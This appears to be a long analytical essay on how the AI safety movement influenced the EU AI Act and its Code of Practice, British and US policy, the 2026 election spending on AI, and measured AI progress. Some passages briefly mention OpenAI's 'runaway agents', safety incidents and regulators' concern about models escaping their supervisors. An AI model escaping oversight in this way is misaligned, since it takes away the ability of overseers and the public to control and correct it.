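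*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), an academic study of what organisations told the EU in public consultations, found that businesses, charities and other groups all supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried about AI than the others and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial interests in AI. That fits what France and Germany did in November 2023. But the study can't show which organisations changed the law, because it measured only what they wanted.

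One passage in the Act's introduction does show the influence of safety research. It lists dangers from powerful models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. Alignment had been a specialist term in the safety movement for years. The list also includes models copying themselves or training other models, dangers that few people outside the movement had discussed before 2022.

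FLI and its allies probably helped bring general-purpose models into the negotiations a year or more before most politicians had heard of them. Ideas from the safety movement then influenced which dangers the upper tier covers. Without the movement, the EU would probably still have regulated these models after ChatGPT, but with more attention to copyright and bias and less to loss of control.

### The Code of Practice

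The Act gives little detail on how to test a model for systemic risk, leaving that to a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), 13 independent experts drew up the code. Three of them chaired the groups responsible for its safety chapter: Yoshua Bengio, the medical AI researcher Matthias Samwald, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, one of the vice-chairs, was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Jeremy Howard attacked.

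The Code is the movement's clearest influence on European rules, because its members helped to write it. The experts didn't have full control, since companies, governments and campaigners commented on three drafts and the Commission had to approve the result. The final Code has 40 measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, and 32 of them are in the safety chapter.

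Under the safety chapter, a developer has to

1. write a safety framework that defines how much risk it will accept;
2. examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation;
3. test the model, usually with the help of independent evaluators;
4. go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable under its framework;
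5. send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model; and
6. report serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, though less clearly under California's SB 53. The fourth step resembles the release ban in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so one company could release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

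The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although their governments had tried to keep such rules out of the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

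### Enforcement and the omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

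The Office's unit for evaluating models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh, who commented on the draft Act in 2021, chairs the panel. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. Safety researchers may therefore have more say in how the EU enforces the rules than they had when it wrote them.

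The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). SB 1047's sponsors had wanted a similar power for California. The European power comes more from product safety law, which has long let officials recall dangerous toys and kettles, than from the safety movement.

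By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and others urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check them.

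The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others, on 19 November 2025. The resulting regulation is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for writing the technical standards that companies need. They published the first of these standards in October 2026. The new dates below come from EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

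| Part of the Act | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

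Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus only gave the EU more time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. The safety movement had little influence on that part of the law.

### What the movement did not write

The chapter on general-purpose models takes up six of the Act's 113 articles. Most of the rest was in the Commission's original plan and grew out of European law on product safety, data protection and discrimination. The high-risk rules cover uses such as marking exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They also cover AI used as a safety component in products, for instance in robot-assisted surgery.

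The bans mostly deal with surveillance and unfair treatment. They forbid companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and they limit police use of live facial recognition in public. Digital rights groups such as EDRi led the campaign against biometric surveillance. FLI made some recommendations on manipulation, but the Commission's draft already included a ban on harmful manipulation.

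European businesses that complain about the Act often mean these rules, which, like Colorado's law on discrimination, did not come from the safety movement.

### Britain's institute without a statute

In Britain the safety movement gained ministers' attention but did not secure a law. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and hosted the summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States and China signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak's government had already put £100 million into a task force on powerful models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written a newspaper essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The task force worked with the evaluator now called METR and became the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind.

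The institute gave safety researchers public money, civil service jobs and early access to some unreleased models. It also passed experience on to Brussels through Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set it up while he was a government adviser and later became a vice-chair of the European Code.

Rishi Sunak said he was in no rush to regulate AI. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law. In February 2025 its ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech.

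When ChatGPT appeared, European negotiators already had a draft AI law to amend, whereas Britain had no AI bill under way. That probably mattered more than how well safety groups lobbied, because the movement had easier access to policymakers in London than in Brussels, yet the EU ended up with stronger powers to test models. The AI Office could fine a company that refused to let it test a model, while the British institute depends on the company's consent.

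## What safety groups won and lost in Washington

The United States still has no federal statute on the dangers of frontier AI. Safety groups got a national reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order, but President Trump cancelled the order fifteen months later. Since then, the groups have spent much of their effort in Washington defending state laws from politicians who want to override them. They have mostly been on the winning side in Congress, nearly always as part of a much larger coalition.

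### Biden's order and the paid fellows

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covered topics ranging from biased hiring software to visas for engineers, and one section dealt with frontier models. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry, so he didn't need a vote in Congress.

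Critics suspected that safety money had bought this influence. Earlier that month, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft the order, including its reporting rule.

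Outside groups have long paid for experts on Capitol Hill, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973. But Open Philanthropy also had its own views on AI policy, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic, so Politico was right to look into the arrangement. The money seems to have achieved more in the White House than in Congress. The reporting rule closely resembles what safety researchers had proposed, and RAND helped draft it, which makes it the movement's clearest federal success. Congress passed no law on frontier models, although the fellows there attracted most of the attention.

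In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held many of the Senate's discussions about AI behind closed doors, which made some safety campaigners unhappy. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall writing to him that June, with Encode Justice, to object to the off-the-record meetings. Their complaint suggests that the safety movement did not control the process.

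Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Few if any companies had trained a model above the threshold by then, and the Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for regular reports but never finished them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how the AI industry joined the rush to donate to the incoming president. But the Republican platform had already promised in July 2024, months before those donations, to repeal the order, so the election probably mattered more than the money. The government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

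### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote a Senate version under which states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. Lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported a moratorium. Amodei called the ten-year version "far too blunt an instrument".

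Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it, but so did many people with no interest in superintelligence. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress in protest. Unions, child-safety groups, musicians and Steve Bannon also opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, probably decided the outcome. Her state had recently passed a law to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying that it would let big technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed it than voted to remove it, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Safety groups helped to organise the resistance, but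 Blackburn gave different reasons from theirs, and the governors would have objected anyway.

### Trump's order against state laws

The moratorium's supporters soon planned another attempt (Brennan Center, 2025). In November, Republican leaders were again circulating language to block state AI laws and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By early December they had given up. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

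Safety groups were better organised this time. The same article cites a *Forbes* profile of a $150 million lobbying war over states' rights to regulate AI. It describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as a dominant group on the states' side, funded by "effective altruism-aligned" donor networks. The group probably influenced this fight more than any safety organisation influenced the July vote. But a defence bill needs support from both parties in the Senate, and Democrats had their own reasons to protect state laws on privacy, hiring and children.

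On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress and signed an order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband money. Safety groups opposed the order but failed to stop it. It had little immediate effect on state laws covering frontier AI, because a president can't cancel a state law without Congress or the courts. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both went ahead within weeks.

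In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to provide the missing authority to preempt state AI laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the White House argued states should not regulate AI development because that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and their power over where companies could build data centres.

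### Audits at the price of state laws

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which gave safety advocates a harder choice. It would place stronger duties on developers than any state had, in exchange for three years of preemption.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and explain how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used only inside the company escapes its supervisors. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day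 violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The largest developers would also undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would enforce the national standards.

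Most safety groups that commented rejected the deal. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it because of preemption. LawAI, a research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

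Someone who cared only about catastrophic risk might have accepted the offer. Advocates had lost mandatory audits in California and New York, and a Republican was now offering them nationwide. In return, advocates would have given up the chance to pass stricter state laws for three years, a long time if they are right about the speed of AI. But Carson also defended the states as protectors of "families and communities", and Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI cited state laws on child safety. Safety groups had defeated earlier preemption plans alongside child-safety campaigners and unions, and a separate bargain could have ended that alliance.

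Their answer probably didn't determine what happened to the draft. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Obernolte and Trahan then took out the part on frontier models and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so the smaller bill did not settle the dispute over preemption.

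In September, OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two years earlier it had opposed California's SB 1047. Also in September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. But the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that its committees had approved over the summer, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Safety groups and their allies had shown that they could help stop a federal bill, but not that they could pass one.

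### Counting the money

Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

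The most useful spending total comes from the news site Transformer, whose tracker uses Federal Election Commission filings from a chosen list of committees with ties to the AI industry (*About This Tracker*). In April, Transformer showed the industry side ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports the tracker's figures for 6 November, by which time the industry side had spent about another $20 million and its opponents about another $41 million.

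Other published totals seem to conflict with Transformer's, mostly because they measure different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker by the writer Molly White. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, gives a figure for the primaries. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports an analysis shared with Axios that also counted individual donors on the safety side. Campaign Legal Center counted what companies and rich individuals gave, whether or not it had been spent. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) repeats the amount Leading the Future announced it had raised.

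| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3m | Spending for or against candidates by AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November: $27.9m by the industry side, $44.4m by safety and populist groups | Transformer, in Gage |
| $79m | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | White, in Stan |
| $50.7m | Spending by the two main networks in primaries only | Sledge |
| $48m | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | Curi |
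| Over $180m | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $140m | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |

The $180 million includes gifts on both sides, and some of it was not for elections. Anthropic, for instance, gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, and Sledge notes that it did so on the condition that the money not go to elections. Curi's figure for the safety side is three weeks older than Transformer's but higher, because individuals can donate directly to a campaign instead of through a super PAC.

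Even totals with similar definitions are accurate only to within several million dollars. Transformer's own newsletter put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, slightly more than the tracker showed for the whole industry side in November. In the South Carolina Senate race, official filings show that the network spent $3.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. By every count, Leading the Future used much less of its money than its rivals had feared. It still had just over $20 million after the election.

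The safety movement also spent less than the $44.4 million. Gage separates Public First from two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which mainly object to the power of the companies that control AI. Guardrails draws on teachers' unions as well as AI workers, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. The two groups attacked many of the politicians that safety donors would, but for different reasons.

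Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political donations were closer to Anthropic's side than to Brockman's. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because his employees revolted. This revolt and Anthropic's role made the contest more complicated than one between the industry and the safety movement.

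### The Bores race

The two networks spent more than two-fifths of their primary money on one candidate, Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. WYSU (2026) reported that an early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By March Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attack ads, but a poll for Public First's non-profit put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

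Bores lost to Lasher in June, even though his supporters outspent his opponents by a wide margin. Stan reports about $15 million spent for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him, or roughly $23 million in total. The Intercept puts the total at $21.3 million. The difference may come from rounding or from allied groups that The Intercept left out.

Leading the Future could claim that it had punished a legislator who regulated AI, but if it wanted to frighten others, the plan went badly. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded the next day that candidates who favoured regulation were "far from silenced". Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The threat also led opponents to donate. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi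 that he began giving because he feared a rich and "ruthless" group would scare politicians into silence.

The networks became more cautious after New York. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Some of Leading the Future's later choices had little to do with its original aim. Hashim and Irwin note that it spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

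### What the money bought in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Leading the Future lost its three main competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted 10 candidates between them, and all 10 lost. California voters elected Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, to the House. Public First had put $3 million into a super PAC that backed him.

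Public First's record suggests that these results had more to do with party than with support for regulation. The group backed candidates from both parties. Of those Gage names, all four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If Public First's money or message had decided races, more of its Republicans should have won. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First.

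One populist victory is harder to explain by party affiliation. Guardrails opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and he lost as well, but one race isn't enough evidence that AI was the reason.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, warns that industry super PACs inflate their success rates by giving small amounts to candidates who are certain to win. A group's success rate can also be inflated if it opposes vulnerable Republicans in a year when Democrats gain more than 40 House seats. The group's spending probably had its largest effect earlier, when candidates learned from it that an attack from Leading the Future would bring in money from the other side.

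### The September backlash

The argument over money became more personal after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. Tyler Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, produced the most detailed study of the attacks on safety advocates that followed. He has a side in the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that accuses AI companies of breaking their safety promises and was subpoenaed by OpenAI in 2025.

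Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to gather the 10,000 posts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", a third attacked the evaluator METR, and a fourth argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, but they became much more frequent just afterward.

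The loudest accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen's investment firm, the White House, the All-In podcast and two other political groups that oppose regulation. Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who regard safety fears as company marketing. He accepts that safety groups are well funded too and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest.

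The study is good evidence that organisations with a stake in light regulation promoted these attacks, but much weaker evidence that they coordinated them. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were major news, so critics who had never spoken to each other would also have begun posting at the same time. To show coordination, Johnston would need something like shared drafts, payments, or identical wording that appeared before the news. He also didn't collect safety advocates' posts in the same way. A similar search for people who praised Coxon might well have found a network of accounts with ties to Coefficient Giving.

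### A public that was already angry

Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This public concern would be the movement's greatest achievement if campaigners had caused it.

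Some public worry about AI predates the campaigns. On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter, Hickok told a House committee that Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. At the time, few people outside the field had heard of the organisations behind the letter.

Much of today's anger is also about issues the movement has rarely campaigned on. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. In November, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota.

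NBC's exit poll is the hardest to interpret. It found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the poll combined the two, voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, notes that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue. People can call something a major factor when a pollster mentions it and still vote mainly on prices or their opinion of Trump.

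The Quinnipiac result has the same problem. It is compatible with Seismic's 2025 finding that extinction came last among people's worries about AI, because someone can worry about several dangers and still put jobs first. Safety groups could fairly say that most Americans share their fear, but not that most want Congress to deal with it first.

There is better evidence that warnings made people pay attention. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. That week followed Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and both men's fears came out of the safety movement. But the summer's break-outs had already made people uneasy, and without them, Coxon's warning might have attracted far less attention. The movement probably gave people who already disliked AI another reason to distrust it and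 ready-made proposals for what to do.

### The next Congress

Democrats began to argue about AI almost as soon as they had won. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate. He asked for a plan on the first day and suggested a select committee. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) linked his proposal to a wider debate among Democrats about how to act quickly.

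Safety demands now appear alongside other complaints, as they do in Hickenlooper's letter (2026). He begins with young people who can't find a first job, families worried about energy bills, and farmers who fear that data centres will take their water, before turning to experts' warnings of a catastrophe. His proposals include outside evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. Until recently, only a small part of the safety movement supported such a ban. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who ran for Michigan's Senate seat, also called for one during his campaign.

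Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). He lost the leadership race to Schumer. O'Rourke (2026), a former Democratic congressman who wants stricter rules, complained on 3 December that the party's senators had chosen Schumer, who he thinks has not treated AI as urgent. The senators had many other reasons for their choice, so the result is a poor measure of their views on AI.

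The Trump administration has also moved a little, despite the president's talk of a hoax. In June he signed an order for voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. In October a body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin report that the group commissioned a study of AI risks, including loss of control of a model, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up an incident reporting system.

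A federal law will still need Republican support. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to advance, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Many Republicans want preemption in return for any national standard. Safety groups refused that exchange in June, when the alternative was keeping the state laws they had. They may find it harder to refuse a stronger federal bill in 2027, particularly if some of their allies care more about child safety or jobs than about frontier models.

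## Whether AI progress slowed

AI progress did not visibly slow after safety laws took effect. It sped up in 2024, before the laws, and has stayed fast since. Progress might have been faster without the laws, but those in force cost large developers little, and none makes a developer wait for permission. The clearest delays came from companies' own decisions and from American limits on chip sales to China, and the safety movement contributed to both.

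### The measured pace

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now several working days.

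A second measure is an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. To check whether the change was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures and compared how well each curve predicted the later ones. Three measures showed a clear acceleration. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration.

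The dates of the laws count against the claim that they slowed AI progress. The index kept climbing after the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, the best score would have reached 167 to 169 by November 2026, depending on which early reasoning model one starts from. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which put it four to six months ahead of the trend.

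Progress at Anthropic may have sped up even more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from using AI to do AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

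Forecasts give a rough idea of what people expected before the laws began. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them.

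If regulation had slowed AI a lot, progress might have fallen short of such forecasts, but forecasts can also be wrong for other reasons. Todd says he underestimated progress partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. He also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Petti attacked. Nothing ties the 10–30% shortfall to a law, and *AI 2027* may have predicted too fast a pace, though an opponent of regulation could call the shortfall a slowdown.

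All these measures favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. METR also asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, and according to Faisal, its staff judged none of the designs good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Where models had to succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Progress on messier work may therefore be slower than these measures suggest. But companies find such tasks harder to train on, which explains the gap even if regulation had no effect.

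### What a brake would look like in the data

AI progress could speed up even if safety pressure was holding it back, because several other things were pushing it forward while the laws took effect. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI had also begun to do some of the research. If the time horizon would have doubled every 3.3 months without any safety pressure, it would have grown about 12-fold in a year instead of 10-fold, and observers would have called either result astonishing.

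Safety pressure could slow progress in two ways, and they leave different traces. Companies might finish each model at the usual speed but hold it back for a month of extra tests. Or the pressure might slow the research itself, so that each improvement takes longer than it otherwise would. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). A delay of *k* months changes this to 2^((*t* − *k*)/*d*), which is lower by the same proportion at every date. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-month delay makes the horizon about 18% lower than it would have been.

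| | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 10.1-fold | 102-fold |
| The same, with every release one month late | 8.3-fold (18% lower) | 84-fold (18% lower) |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8-fold (21% lower) | 64-fold (37% lower) |

A fixed delay and slower research look almost the same after one year. They are clearly different after two, because a fixed delay leaves the growth rate unchanged, while slower research makes progress fall further behind over time.

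A one-month delay would be very hard to see in the public record. If companies had always held models back for a month, the whole trend line would be slightly lower, and there would be no undelayed line to compare it with. If they began in January 2026, the time horizon would drop 18% below its trend around that date. But weeks or months often pass between record-setting models, and the measurements are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

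Slower research is easier to detect, since estimates of the doubling time are much steadier. ErnestScribbler found that they moved by less than 10% however he analysed the data. But a change from 3.6 to 4 months is still too small to identify. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an earlier METR estimate of 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days, or about 3.4 to 5.2 months, which includes both figures. If the doubling time returned to the old seven months, the horizon would grow only about threefold in a year, and METR would probably notice within months. The data can therefore provide evidence against a drastic slowdown since the laws began, but not against a mild one.

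Outsiders could learn more about release delays if companies published results for models they haven't released. Anthropic recently published some. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models show that progress accelerated.

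A company that holds back a model may therefore delay its benefits to customers without slowing its own research. Opponents who worry about patients waiting for cures can fairly object to the delay. Advocates who want time to learn how to control AI gain less time than the length of the delay, because the company can already use the withheld model to build the next one.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

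Any delay so far from complying with frontier AI laws could only have come from SB 53 or the European rules. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, although companies may have started preparing for them.

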